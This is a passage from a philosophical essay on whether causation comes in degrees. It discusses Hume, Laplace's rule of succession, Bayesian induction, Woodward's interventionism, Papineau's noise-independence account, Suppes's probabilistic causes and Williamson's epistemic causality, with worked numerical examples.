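The weakness of this answer is that it relies on an exceptionless regularity nobody has observed. Epidemiologists have observed only frequencies. Hume is confident that there is always a hidden cause because people have found one in many other cases, but that is an induction, and quantum mechanics gives us a reason to doubt its conclusion. Physicists can calculate the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but on the usual understanding of the theory, nothing about the atom settles whether it will.

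We could instead loosen the regularity. A law might be that a fixed proportion of smokers get lung cancer, just as a fixed proportion of Hume's ships return. Causation between kinds of event would then have degrees, since a proportion can be anything from 0 to 1. But we can't work out from a proportion what happened in a particular case. Men who have never smoked have a 0.6 per cent risk of lung cancer by 75, so about 1 in 24 of the smokers who get the disease would probably have got it anyway, but we can't identify them from the proportion.

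David Lewis still treated causation between single events as a yes-or-no matter. In a 1986 postscript to his paper "Causation", he proposed that one event depends on another if its chance would have been very much smaller without the other. The German smoker's chance of cancer would have been about 24 times smaller if he had never smoked, so his smoking counts as a cause if he gets cancer. But "very much smaller" has no sharp boundary. The proposal also needs real chances, and if hidden factors settled in advance who would get cancer, his chance was always either 0 or 100 per cent, not 14.

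The regularity theory's requirement that *like* events go together also involves degrees, because events can be more or less alike. A giant meteor probably wiped out the dinosaurs, but the next one will not, because they are already gone. To count the first meteor as a cause, we need a looser regularity, such as that mass extinctions follow large impacts, and we have to decide how loose to make it. If we describe each event so narrowly that nothing else resembles it, then whatever followed it has always followed events of that kind, and the theory would count everything that happened just before an event and near it as a cause of it.

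Not every regularity is causal. Cocks crow before sunrise every day without making the sun rise. Mill answered that only regularities that are laws of nature count, and Frank Ramsey and Lewis later developed his idea that the laws belong to whichever true system of generalisations best balances simplicity and informativeness. People can disagree about how to weigh the two, so a borderline regularity could be a law on one weighting and an accident on another. That would make it unclear whether one thing causes another, but it would not follow that causation comes in degrees.

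### Twenty successes, then a thousand more

Even if a causal claim does assert a strict regularity, observation gives it surprisingly little support. Suppose a treatment has worked in all of 20 trials. Assume that it has some fixed success rate, and that beforehand every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If we average over all the rates, the probability of N successes in N trials is 1/(N + 1). Dividing the figure for N + 1 trials by the figure for N gives the probability that the next trial will succeed too:

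(N + 1) / (N + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another success after 20 out of 20 is 21/22, or about 0.95. More generally, after N successes out of N, the probability of k more in a row is (N + 1) / (N + k + 1). For 1,000 more successes, this is 21/1021, or about 0.02. Someone who follows the rule should therefore be 95 per cent sure that the treatment will work next time and 98 per cent sure that it will fail at least once in the next 1,000 trials.

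Even after a million successes, the probability of a million more is about one half, and the probability that the treatment will never fail is still zero. The uniform prior spreads probability evenly over all success rates from 0 to 1, so it gives zero probability to any single rate. That includes a rate of exactly 1, which means the prior rules out the strict law before the first trial.

If the strict law has a prior of 0.1, with the remaining 0.9 spread evenly over the success rates as before, 20 successes raise the credence in the law to 0.70. The law makes those successes certain, while the alternative gives them a probability of 1/21, so the Bayes factor is 21 and the odds rise from 1:9 to 21:9.

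| Prior for the strict law | Credence in the law after 20 successes | Probability that the next trial succeeds | Probability that the next 1,000 all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.175 | 0.963 | 0.192 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.986 | 0.706 |
| 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.998 | 0.955 |

After the same 20 successes, four people with these priors would almost agree about the next trial but disagree sharply about the next thousand. The successes multiply the odds on the law by 21, but the first person's odds started at zero and so stay there. A failure on the 21st trial would remove the disagreement, because everybody's credence in the law would drop to zero and everybody would give the next trial a 21/23 chance of success, or about 0.91.

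The prediction about the next trial also depends on the prior. Suppose someone gives a prior of 0.1 to the strict law and another 0.1 to the odd law that the treatment works exactly 20 times and then never again. Both laws fit the 20 successes perfectly, so each ends with a credence of 0.42, and the probability of success on the next trial is only 0.57. Nelson Goodman made the same point about emeralds with an invented word, "grue", for things that are green if we examine them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue. Hardly anyone expects blue emeralds afterwards, but the emeralds examined so far support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, with a Bayes factor of 1.

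Spreading the prior evenly does not provide a neutral starting point either, because the result depends on what it is spread over. Laplace gave equal weight to every success rate, but it seems just as fair to give equal weight to every possible sequence of successes and failures. Two sequences of 21 trials begin with 20 successes, and one of them ends with a failure, so the probability of another success is then one half, the same as it would be after 20 failures.

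### Does Bayes' rule answer Hume?

Hume thought that we expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, not because of any argument. The fact that these expectations have usually come true supports them only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past.

Howson (2000) argues in *Hume's Problem* that Hume was right and that Bayesian reasoning shows why. A sound inductive argument needs an assumption, besides the data, that favours some possibilities over others. In Bayesian reasoning, the prior is that assumption. Someone who gives the strict law a prior of 0.1 and sees 20 successes must move to 0.70 to be consistent, just as someone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction must accept its conclusion. Howson concludes that there is a genuine logic of induction but that, like deductive logic, it cannot justify its own premises.

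The same argument applies to people who think that a universal law should always have a prior of zero. Karl Popper held this view, partly because he thought each law has infinitely many rivals and none deserves more credence than the others. Howson replies that a prior of zero is as much an assumption as a prior of 0.1. He calls it dogmatic, because no evidence can change it. But nobody can avoid dogmatism entirely. At most ten rival hypotheses can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so all the hypotheses with a nonzero probability would fit in a single, possibly infinite, list. Even an infinite list can't include every infinite sequence of successes and failures, so every prior gives most of these sequences a probability of zero.

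Not everyone accepts that this is the best we can do. Richard Price, who published Bayes's essay after his death, thought that Bayes had refuted Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes several attempts to justify induction without an empirical assumption, including an appeal to explanation by David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster. They argue that if a coin keeps landing heads, it would be unreasonable to put this down to luck, and we should infer that something makes it land heads and will continue to do so. They hold that inferring the best explanation is part of being rational and needs no support from experience.

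The obvious objection is that a law holding only until today would explain the past equally well. Foster answers that a law limited to one period is more mysterious than one that always holds. He may be right, but in Bayesian terms he is giving the time-limited law a lower prior, and Howson argued that nobody can show that such a prior is correct.

Donald Williams and David Stove argued that our own sample probably resembles the population it comes from, because most large samples do. Whatever proportion of a large population has some property, roughly 95 per cent or more of all possible samples of 1,000 come within about 3 percentage points of it. This is a good argument for an opinion poll, which can reach anyone in the population. It's weaker for the future, because tomorrow's cases had no chance of being in our samples.

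Michael Huemer defends equal weights, but only at the most basic level of explanation. If the treatment's success rate explains the sequence of results, we should spread our credence evenly over the rates, not the sequences. This is a reason to prefer Laplace's prior to the one that doesn't let us learn from past results. But a strict law would still have a probability of zero unless we also had a reason to single out the rate of exactly 1.

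In practice, scientists take such reasons from what they know about the subject. According to John Norton's material theory of induction, all such reasons come from this knowledge. One sample of bismuth is enough to establish its melting point, because chemists know that pure samples of an element melt at the same temperature. The same inference would fail for wax, because different waxes melt at different temperatures. Such background knowledge explains why a researcher might reasonably begin with a prior of 0.1 for one law and 0.0001 for another. Hume would ask how chemists know that the next element will behave like the others.

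### Was Hume's probability Bayesian?

Hume wrote the *Treatise* long before Bayes's essay appeared in 1763, and he never referred to the essay. Scholars disagree about whether his account of probability nevertheless follows Bayesian rules. Barry Gower argued in 1991 that it is essentially non-Bayesian. Alberto Mura replied in 1998 that Hume had informally worked out a sound system of inductive logic that anticipated Rudolf Carnap's in the twentieth century.

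Two of Hume's principles support Mura. Hume gives every past experiment "the same weight", so it does not matter whether the one lost ship sailed first or last. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and Laplace's rule has it. Hume also thinks each favourable instance strengthens the belief. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of another success likewise rises from 1/2 before any trials to 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two.

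Hume's passage on conflicting experience fits least well. He says that opposing images destroy each other, and the mind keeps only the force that remains "after substracting the inferior". Nineteen returns and one loss would leave a force of 18. If he meant 18 out of 20, or 0.9, he was only using an unusual scale, with even odds at 0 and certainty at 1, and 0.9 converts to a probability of 0.95. If he meant the surplus itself, it cannot be a probability. A record of 190 returns and 10 losses would produce ten times as much belief as 19 and 1. A record of 10,001 and 10,000 would produce as much as a single success with no failures, although Laplace's rule gives just over 0.5 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

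The first reading seems more likely because Hume also says that past experiments divide the force of the habit into equal shares, and the shares of a fixed total depend only on proportions. This favours Mura, though Hume gives no rule for how much more twenty experiments should count than two.

Howson doesn't regard Hume as a probabilist in the modern sense but thinks that his instincts about probability were sound. His example is Hume's rule that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous still. Building on a proof by Donald Gillies, Howson lets p be the prior probability of the miracle and q the probability that witnesses report it although it did not happen. If they would certainly have reported a real miracle, Bayes' rule gives it a posterior of

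p / (p + q)

The posterior probability of the miracle is above one half exactly when q, the chance of a false report, is smaller than p, the miracle's prior probability, as Hume's rule requires. If the prior is one in a million and the chance of a false report is one in 10,000, the posterior is about 1 per cent.

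## Does defining a cause by intervention leave room for degrees?

If someone silenced every cock before dawn, the sun would still rise, so crowing does not cause sunrise. In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward based a definition of causation on this kind of test, and his view is called interventionism. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X, with suitable other variables held fixed, would change Y or its probability.

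According to the definition Eberhardt quotes in *Direct Cause*, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or Y's probability distribution, while further interventions hold every other variable in the set at some value. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and a change in X makes a difference to Y when variables off the chain are held fixed. X is a total cause of Y if changing X alone would change Y.

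A direct cause need not be a total cause. In an example from Eberhardt, A directly makes C more likely but also promotes B, which makes C less likely. A raises the chance of C from 0.2 to 0.6 when B is present, and from 0.84 to 0.92 when B is absent. But B occurs in 69 per cent of cases with A and 22 per cent of cases without it, so the overall chance of C is 0.70 with or without A.

Not every change to X counts as an intervention. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide who drinks coffee in the evening, and wants to know whether coffee disturbs sleep. The toss must meet four conditions, which Woodward sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*:

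- The toss alone settles who drinks coffee.
- It does not affect sleep by any route except the coffee.
- Nothing that affects sleep by another route, such as a stressful job, influences the toss.
- It leaves all other causes of sleep unchanged, except those through which the coffee itself acts.

Nothing here mentions a human being, so a natural event can be an intervention too.

### A low bar

X is a cause of Y if even one possible intervention on X would change Y, by any amount. According to Eberhardt, Woodward deliberately made this requirement weak to include causes that work only in combination. Filling the tank does nothing for a car with a flat battery, but it helps when the battery is charged, so it is a cause of the car's starting. By the same standard, a drug that cures one extra patient in a million is as much a cause as one that cures everybody.

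Whether one variable directly causes another can depend on which variables are in the set. In Eberhardt's main example, X acts on Z through Y, and may also act on Z directly. When Y is present, the direct effect lowers the chance of Z by 0.15 in 12 per cent of cases and raises it by 0.10 in another 18 per cent. Two unrecorded factors determine which cases are which, and the average effect is exactly zero. A researcher who recorded only X, Y and Z could randomise any of them and never detect the direct link, so X is not a direct cause of Z relative to those three variables. It becomes one if the two hidden factors are added to the set. Direct causation is therefore relative to a set of variables, but that doesn't make it a matter of degree.

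Marcellesi objects that requiring an intervention to be only logically possible makes it too easy for something to count as a cause. There is a logically possible world in which giving people birth control pills changes whether they have epilepsy, so the pills would count as a cause of epilepsy. An interventionist can reply that the intervention need only be logically possible, but that we should use the actual laws to work out its effects. Woodward already treats the Moon this way. Perhaps no physical process could change the Moon's pull without also disturbing the tides by another route, but we can still use Newton's theory to calculate what the tides would do if only the pull changed. We have no comparable medical reason to expect the pills to change whether someone has epilepsy.

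### If everything affects everything else a little

If any effect, however small, counts as causation, the Bayesian comparison between a graph with an arrow and a graph without one may be pointless. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that nearly everything in the social sciences correlates with nearly everything else, which he called the "crud factor". He and David Lykken compared 15 items from a questionnaire that 57,000 Minnesota high-school students had answered, and all 105 pairs showed a statistically significant association. Similarly, the statistician John Tukey thought it foolish to ask whether two treatments in an experiment have different effects, because they always do "in some decimal place".

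Anyone who agrees with Tukey assigns a prior probability of zero to the graph without an arrow. The answer to "Is there a link?" is then yes before any data arrive, and only the size and direction of the effect are worth estimating. Largely for this reason, statisticians such as Andrew Gelman recommend estimating effects rather than testing whether they are zero.

Meehl's figures are weaker evidence about causes than about correlations. A single hidden factor, such as social class, could influence all 15 items and make all 105 pairs correlate, even if no item affected another. Intervening on one item would then leave the other 14 unchanged. Tukey's point avoids this weakness because he was writing about treatments that researchers assign.

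Some effects seem to be exactly zero. Measurements on two entangled particles correlate, but on the usual reading of quantum theory nobody can use one measurement to influence the result of the other. Such cases are harder to find in medicine and psychology, because almost any two things in one body or mind have some causal path between them.

Harold Jeffreys, who helped to revive Bayesian statistics in the 1930s, gave the hypothesis of no effect a substantial prior probability. He argued that scientists take such hypotheses seriously, and that a prior of zero would make them impossible to confirm, just as Laplace's uniform prior does for strict laws. This argument will not persuade someone who is sure that there is always some effect, because she has no wish to confirm that there is none.

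In 1987 James Berger and Mohan Delampady defended tests of exactly zero as approximations to tests of "very close to zero". Suppose we want to know whether a treatment changes a recovery rate of about one half by more than 0.001. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone gives the observed difference a standard deviation (the standard error) of about 0.022. Results that are probable if the effect is exactly zero are therefore almost as probable if it is 0.001. With about 31,000 people in each group, the standard error is still four times as large as an effect of 0.001, and replacing "exactly zero" with "anywhere within 0.001 of zero" changes the probability of a result two standard errors from zero by only about 3 per cent.

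The approximation fails with millions of people. A trial with nearly four million in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.001 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The researcher would then have to decide how small an effect to ignore, which depends on how she wants to use the answer. Woodward's definition doesn't contain such a threshold.

Researchers who infer causal graphs from correlations also rely on some correlations being exactly zero. They usually assume faithfulness, meaning that if two variables are uncorrelated, neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Effects that cancel exactly violate this assumption, but Eberhardt cites a proof by Christopher Meek that such cancellation has "measure zero", so causal strengths drawn at random from a continuous range would almost certainly not cancel.

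By the same reasoning, no strength would be exactly zero, and every pair of variables would have an arrow between them. A researcher who dismisses exact cancellations but keeps missing arrows needs a reason to treat the two differently. She could say that a missing arrow has an explanation, since nothing leads from ice cream sales to pool visits, whereas an exact cancellation would be a coincidence. That seems a good reason, but it comes from what she knows about ice cream and pools. Without such knowledge, Tukey's argument is hard to reject.

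### What interventionists do grade

If most things affect most others, we need a way to tell which causal links are important. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Christopher Hitchcock's commentary on Woodward, describes one of Woodward's main proposals, that philosophers should study how kinds of causal relationship differ from each other, and not only how causal relationships differ from non-causal ones. In 2010 Woodward described stability, specificity and proportionality as features that causal relationships have to different degrees.

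A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes Samantha, who cannot read because her racist society denies schooling to anyone with dark skin. Her genes for dark skin are a cause of her illiteracy on Woodward's definition, since she would have gone to school if she had different ones. But this link would disappear in a fairer society, while the link between her genes and her skin colour would remain. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, had already argued that how sensitive a causal link is to its circumstances affects how people judge it.

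Specificity is how finely we can control an effect by changing its cause. Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, uses the example of a light switch. A switch that always turns the light on and off is as specific as possible, and one that leaves the light on half the time whatever its setting is not specific at all. One measure, by Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, is the number of bits by which setting the switch reduces our uncertainty about the light. If both settings are equally common, the perfect switch scores 1 bit, the useless one scores 0, and one that works nine times in ten scores about 0.53. A dimmer with eight equally common settings, each giving a different brightness, scores 3.

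Lüchinger finds that this measure of specificity does not always rise and fall with a measure of how much a cause changes the probability of its effect, so specificity is not the same as causal strength. Oddly, the score depends on how often each setting occurs, as it does in Suppes's measure of strength. If people leave the perfect switch on 99 per cent of the time, the switch scores only 0.08, although they have as much control over the light as before.

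A causal claim is proportional if it contains all the relevant detail and no irrelevant detail. A trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at anything red and then shows it a scarlet cloth. "It pecked because the cloth was red" is better than "it pecked because the cloth was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson cloth. Replying to Hitchcock in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward explained proportionality as the extent to which a causal claim captures the full range of ways the effect depends on the cause.

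Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that such criteria recommend explanations that are either too detailed or so general as to be almost empty. For example, if we consider only scarlet and cyan cloths for the pigeon, "scarlet" matches the pecking perfectly and "red" has no advantage. We therefore have to choose the right range of cloths first to get the verdict we wanted.

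*Causal selection in context* (2025) explains that philosophers use these features to say why scientists emphasise some causes over others. Interventionists can accept this without calling a stable cause "more of a cause" than an unstable one. Samantha's genes are a cause of her illiteracy as long as she lives where she does, and the fact that her society could change doesn't make them only partly a cause now.

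### Partial belief in a definite claim

Interventionists can still have any degree of credence in a causal claim. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that their account ties causation to a single kind of test. Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we can confirm a causal claim with purely observational data. The data then confirm a claim about what would happen if someone intervened.

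His entry describes two sets of equations that fit the same observations. With simple numbers, they could be:

Y = X + U and Z = X + 2Y + V

Y = X + U and Z = 3X + W

Here U, V and W are unmeasured influences, and W equals 2U + V. Substituting the equation for Y into the first equation for Z gives the second, so no one could distinguish the two systems from records of X, Y and Z alone. But an intervention that raises Y by one unit would raise Z by 2 in the first system and leave it unchanged in the second. A researcher might have a credence of 0.7 in the first system and 0.3 in the second until an experiment on Y moved one of those credences close to 1, but Y is not 70 per cent of a cause of Z on either hypothesis.

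### Is the definition circular?

All four conditions on the coin toss use causal terms, so Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions, which he defines causally. Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" sums up the consequence for evidence, which is that an experiment supports a causal claim only if we already accept some other causal claims.

Peter Menzies and Huw Price tried to avoid the circle in 1993. In their theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B, and we know what it is to bring something about from our own experience of acting. But a person who has seen that the air pressure is falling may freely choose to move a barometer's needle to "storm". Her choices will be correlated with storms, though the needle does not cause them. The theory also has trouble with the causes of earthquakes, because nobody can move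 continental plates. Menzies and Price appealed to the resemblance between real plates and the models that seismologists can manipulate. Woodward objects that a model is a good guide only if the same causes are at work in it, so the theory again relies on the idea of causation.

Woodward replies that the circle is harmless. To check whether the coin toss was an intervention, a researcher needs to know what influenced the toss and whether it affected sleep by some other route, but not whether coffee affects sleep, which is the question she wants to answer. Woodward's definition also counts a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death, because watering it would have saved it. Philosophers who think that a cause must transfer energy or something similar to its effect disagree.

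This is convincing as a defence of the definition, but the need for causal assumptions still limits what evidence can do, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much. Suppose that, in a proper intervention, a trial result is certain if a drug works and has a probability of 0.05 if it doesn't. Suppose also that if the trial was not a proper intervention, perhaps because nurses gave the treated patients more attention, the result was certain whether or not the drug works. A researcher with a credence of 0.9 that the trial was proper should use a Bayes factor of 1 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1), or about 6.9, instead of 20. If she starts undecided about the drug, she should end with a credence of 0.87 that it works, not 0.95. She can investigate how the nurses behaved, but that will involve further causal assumptions. Howson reached a similar conclusion about induction in general.

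### Papineau's alternative

David Papineau thinks we can say what causation is without using causal terms. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau 2025) starts from the fact that researchers can often learn about causes from correlations. Suppose weight and anxiety are uncorrelated in some population but both correlate with blood pressure. If the data leave out no common causes, weight and anxiety must both influence blood pressure. Why does this inference work?

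Papineau's explanation concerns the small influences that researchers leave out of their equations and call noise. If weight and anxiety each add one unit of blood pressure per unit, then

blood pressure = weight + anxiety + noise

We can rearrange this equation to make weight depend on blood pressure, and the new equation will be just as true. But the "noise" term for weight will then consist of anxiety and the original noise, both of which also contribute to blood pressure. The noise terms for the three quantities are independent of one another only in the original order. For Papineau, X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in a system of deterministic laws arranged so that the noise terms are independent.

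This explains why correlations are evidence of causal links. Two quantities that depend on entirely separate sources of noise will be independent, so if they correlate, one must depend on the other or both on something else. It would also settle which of the two systems of equations above is causal. If U and V are independent, then W, which contains U, is not independent of U, so the first system is the causal one.

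Whether X comes before Y in such a system is a yes-or-no matter, and Papineau notes that correlations can establish this without showing how much X affects Y. He treats strength as a separate quantity and gives the difference measure a simple interpretation. Suppose coffee would keep a woman awake on half of all nights, and something else independently ruins her sleep on a fifth of nights. Her chance of a bad night is 0.2 without coffee and 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.6, with it. The difference of 0.4 is the proportion of nights on which she would sleep badly with coffee but well without it. If the outcome is not determined in advance, the 0.4 is instead the average difference coffee makes to her chance of a bad night.

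Papineau agrees with Woodward that if an intervention on X changes Y, then X causes Y. But he thinks this tells us little about what causation is, since most actions are not interventions. For example, wealthier parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, and their children would do better in exams anyway, so the choice of school is correlated with another cause of exam results. To know what the school itself contributes, we have to compare children from equally wealthy homes. For Papineau, an intervention is just a way of making sure that such other causes do not interfere. He also wonders why Woodward, who already explains causation in terms of correlations under intervention, does not try to define interventions in terms of correlations as well.

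Woodward and Papineau also differ in how they handle cancelling effects. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancies that would have caused it. If the two effects balanced exactly, giving women the pill would not change how many had thrombosis. Woodward still calls the pill a contributing cause, because it affects thrombosis when pregnancy is held fixed. Michael Strevens has argued that this reply always assumes that some other intervention has no cancelling effects. Papineau avoids the problem by identifying causation with the underlying laws, which can include both effects even when the correlation is zero.

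Woodward might answer that he was not offering a theory of this kind. In *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, he presents interventionism as a contribution to method, not as a claim about what causation ultimately is. Papineau's theory is more ambitious and therefore less secure. It needs deterministic laws, but quantum mechanics suggests that the world is not deterministic. Papineau replies that large-scale events mostly behave as if it were. He also admits that one can construct systems of equations with independent noise that do not match the real causes. He would exclude them by adding requirements, such as that the equations be genuine laws, but leaves the details to a forthcoming book.

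His theory requires as little as Woodward's, since an influence of any size puts X before Y. If every quantity influenced every other, weight and anxiety would never be exactly uncorrelated, and the inference about blood pressure could not begin. In practice, researchers treat a correlation too small to detect as zero, and their conclusions are sound only if the influences they miss this way are too weak to matter.

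## Could a causal relation be nothing more than a degree of belief?

Woodward and Papineau disagree about what causation is, but both think something outside us makes our causal beliefs true or false. A more radical view drops this assumption. If a cause is whatever raises the probability of its effect, and a probability is only a degree of belief, then causation might be a pattern in somebody's credences, and it would come in degrees because credences do.

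The American philosopher Patrick Suppes defined causes in terms of raising probability in *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970). His definitions make sense on any interpretation of probability, so it is best to look at them before asking what happens if the probabilities are degrees of belief.

### Barometers and storms

Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, calls an event a prima facie cause of a later one if the later event is more probable given the earlier one than overall. In a 1915 study, 749 of 818 people (91.6 per cent) escaped cholera, compared with 276 of the 279 who were inoculated (98.9 per cent), so inoculation was a prima facie cause of escaping it. Such a cause is spurious if we can sort the cases by something that happened earlier and find that, within each group, the supposed cause no longer changes the probability of the effect, and genuine if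 we can't.

The standard example is a barometer that falls before a storm. Imagine the records of 1,000 days at a weather station:

| Air pressure | Barometer | Days | Days followed by a storm | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Falls | 190 | 114 | 60% |
| Low | Does not fall | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Normal | Falls | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Normal | Does not fall | 760 | 38 | 5% |

Storms followed 16 per cent of all days, but 50 per cent of the days when the barometer fell (116 out of 230). A falling barometer is therefore a prima facie cause of storms. But the pressure dropped first, and once we sort the days by pressure, the barometer makes no difference to how often storms follow. Hans Reichenbach, who published an equivalent definition in 1956, wrote that the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm.

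The event that screens off a supposed cause must not come later than that cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people with HIV, among whom those who caught it through unprotected sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it in other ways. HIV infection therefore screens off unprotected sex from AIDS, even though it is a step on the way from one to the other. If later events counted, unprotected sex would wrongly count as a spurious cause of AIDS.

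Suppes noticed that anyone who looks at the data first can make almost any prima facie cause spurious. Suppose we list the 69 people in the study who caught cholera. Being one of those people does not depend on the inoculation, and was already a fact before it. Everyone on the list caught the disease, inoculated or not, and nobody else did, so inoculation makes no difference to the rate of disease either on the list or off it. Suppes's remedy was to call a cause genuine only relative to a given set of concepts, which would leave out lists like this one. This works, but it requires someone to choose the concepts.

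Some causes also seem to lower the probability of their effects. In Deborah Rosen's example, a golfer's ball hits a branch and drops into the hole. Before the shot, we would have thought that hitting a branch would make the ball less likely to go in. Suppes replied that the cause was hitting the branch at exactly the right angle, which made the ball almost certain to go in, though we can describe the cause that way only afterwards.

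Suppes was less accommodating about an example from Wesley Salmon. An atom in its fourth energy level drops to the third with probability 3/4 and to the second with probability 1/4. It goes on to the first level with probability 3/4 from the third and 1/4 from the second, and otherwise skips it. Its overall chance of passing through the first level is 9/16 + 1/16, or 10/16, but only 1/4 if it drops to the second. Suppes denied that an atom's going from the fourth level to the second and then the first is a causal chain, though many people would call it one.

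### Whose probabilities?

Most philosophers who define causes in this way have treated the probabilities as frequencies or physical tendencies, which do not depend on what anyone thinks. Suppes treated them as part of a scientific model, although he described himself as "a Bayesian or near Bayesian" about individual events. Brian Skyrms treated them as the degrees of belief of a certain kind of rational agent.

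Now suppose the probabilities are the speaker's credences. A sailor has watched barometers for years but has never heard of air pressure. Her credence in a storm is 0.16 in general and 0.50 when the barometer falls, and she knows of nothing earlier that would screen off one from the other. Falling barometers therefore cause storms by her credences, but not by a meteorologist's. If he explains air pressure to her, they will no longer cause storms by her credences either.

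Medical research would have the same odd effects. Suppes discusses a Norwegian study from 1975 that found 14 lung cancers among 2,642 men with a low intake of vitamin A and 5 among 5,636 others, excluding one type of tumour. He called low intake a prima facie cause, but thought the result too fragile to justify telling heavy smokers to eat carrots. In the 1990s, the American CARET trial gave vitamin A and beta-carotene supplements to people at high risk, and they developed 28 per cent more lung cancers than the placebo group. Supplements are not the same as diet, but the trial gave anyone who believed that vitamin A prevents lung cancer a reason to be less sure. It would be absurd to say that vitamin A also became less protective as their confidence fell.

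Another problem arises once we know the effect has happened. Anyone who has seen a storm has a credence of 1 that it occurred, and nothing can raise a credence above 1. If causes were events that raised our present credences, a storm would have no causes for anyone who knew about it.

### What a perfectly informed reasoner would believe

These problems arise because real people know too little about some things and too much about others. In 2005 Jon Williamson, of the Russo–Williamson thesis, proposed asking instead what a rational person with complete evidence would believe. *Evidence and Epistemic Causality* (Wilde and Williamson 2016) develops the proposal further. The theory, called epistemic causality, resembles Hume's second definition of a cause but replaces the ordinary mind and its habits with an ideal reasoner.

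In *Calibration for Epistemic Causality*, Williamson (2019) compares causal beliefs to credences. Being 0.7 sure of rain is an attitude to rain, not a further belief about probability. Williamson thinks that a causal belief is likewise a kind of belief, not a belief about a causal relation. We recognise it by the predictions, explanations and attempts at control that go with it. In *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine*, Russo and Williamson (2010) describe our causal claims as a map of such inferences. We can infer from a street full of umbrellas that it is raining, but not that banning umbrellas would prevent rain.

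Suppose a woman's evidence leaves two causal graphs open. In both, a stressful job leads to evening coffee and to bad sleep, but only one has an arrow from coffee to bad sleep. Under Williamson's rules, she should accept the arrows that appear in both graphs, reject those that appear in neither, and leave the arrow from coffee to bad sleep undecided. In 2005 he wanted a person's causal beliefs to form a single graph, but a single graph must either include that arrow or omit it, so he now uses the whole set of open graphs. On his account, a causal belief has no intermediate value like a credence of 0.5.

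Whether coffee really disturbs sleep then depends on what she should believe if her evidence were complete. Shan, Taylor and Williamson (2023), in *Epistemic causality and its application to the social and cognitive sciences*, state this in terms of optimal methods, the best possible methods for drawing causal conclusions. A causes B if every optimal method would treat the claim as established, given every particular fact in the past, present and future. A does not cause B if every optimal method would rule the claim out. If the optimal methods disagree, it is indeterminate whether A causes B.

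Nobody will ever have all that evidence, so no actual opinion makes a causal claim true. Even if the sailor persuaded the whole world that falling barometers cause storms, the complete evidence would still include every barometer that fell because someone put it in a jar and pumped out the air, while the weather outside stayed the same. Russo and Williamson insist that there is "still a fact of the matter about what causes what".

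Causation does not come in degrees on this theory. If the optimal methods disagreed about whether a gardener's failure to water a plant caused its death, it would be indeterminate whether the failure was a cause. That is a third verdict besides yes and no, and it does not imply that the failure was half a cause.

Shan and colleagues think that a good method should also tell us how confident to be in a causal claim that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out. Suppose complete evidence warranted a confidence of 0.7 that A causes B. Someone might propose, though Shan and colleagues do not, that A causes B to degree 0.7. But this number would be a poor guide to how much of a cause A is. A year of smoking raises the risk of lung cancer only slightly, but complete evidence should leave almost no doubt that it does, so it would score near 1. The gardener's failure to water the plant might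 score 0.5, although watering would certainly have saved it.

### Can rules for belief settle what causes what?

Williamson's main argument for the epistemic theory is that its rivals fail in particular cases. If a cause must make a difference, the poison did not cause the king's death, because the backup assassin would have shot him anyway. If a mechanism must connect cause and effect, a patient's failure to take his medicine can't have stopped his heart, because an absence is not part of any mechanism. On the epistemic theory, difference-making and mechanisms are evidence of causation, and neither has to be present in every case. Shan and colleagues find it hard to imagine a counterexample to the theory, since an argument good enough to settle a disputed case would also lead every optimal method to the same conclusion.

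I find this less reassuring than they do. If whatever the best methods conclude is true according to the theory, the theory cannot help us work out what they would conclude about the king. The formula would also fit other things, such as chairs, since something is presumably a chair if every optimal method for identifying chairs would count it as one. Shan and colleagues answer that a simpler theory works for chairs, which is that chairs are out there in the world. They turn to rational belief only where simpler theories have failed. Their argument therefore depends on those failures, which Woodward and Papineau would dispute.

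Williamson's theory also appears circular. He says we should fit our causal beliefs to the causal facts, so far as we have evidence of them, and then explains causal facts as ideally rational causal beliefs. He replies that we can use scientific methodology to get from particular facts to causal conclusions, so we do not need to understand the causal facts as beliefs first. But if one method is better than another because it finds the real causes, the account is circular again. Shan and colleagues offer a different standard, that the method should lead to successful prediction, explanation and control. We can check predictions against the record. Control is more difficult, because if we say that a woman improved her sleep by giving up coffee, we have already said that giving it up caused the improvement. Woodward could accept a circle like this because he was not trying to reduce causation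 to anything else. It is more of a problem for a theory on which causation is nothing more than rational belief.

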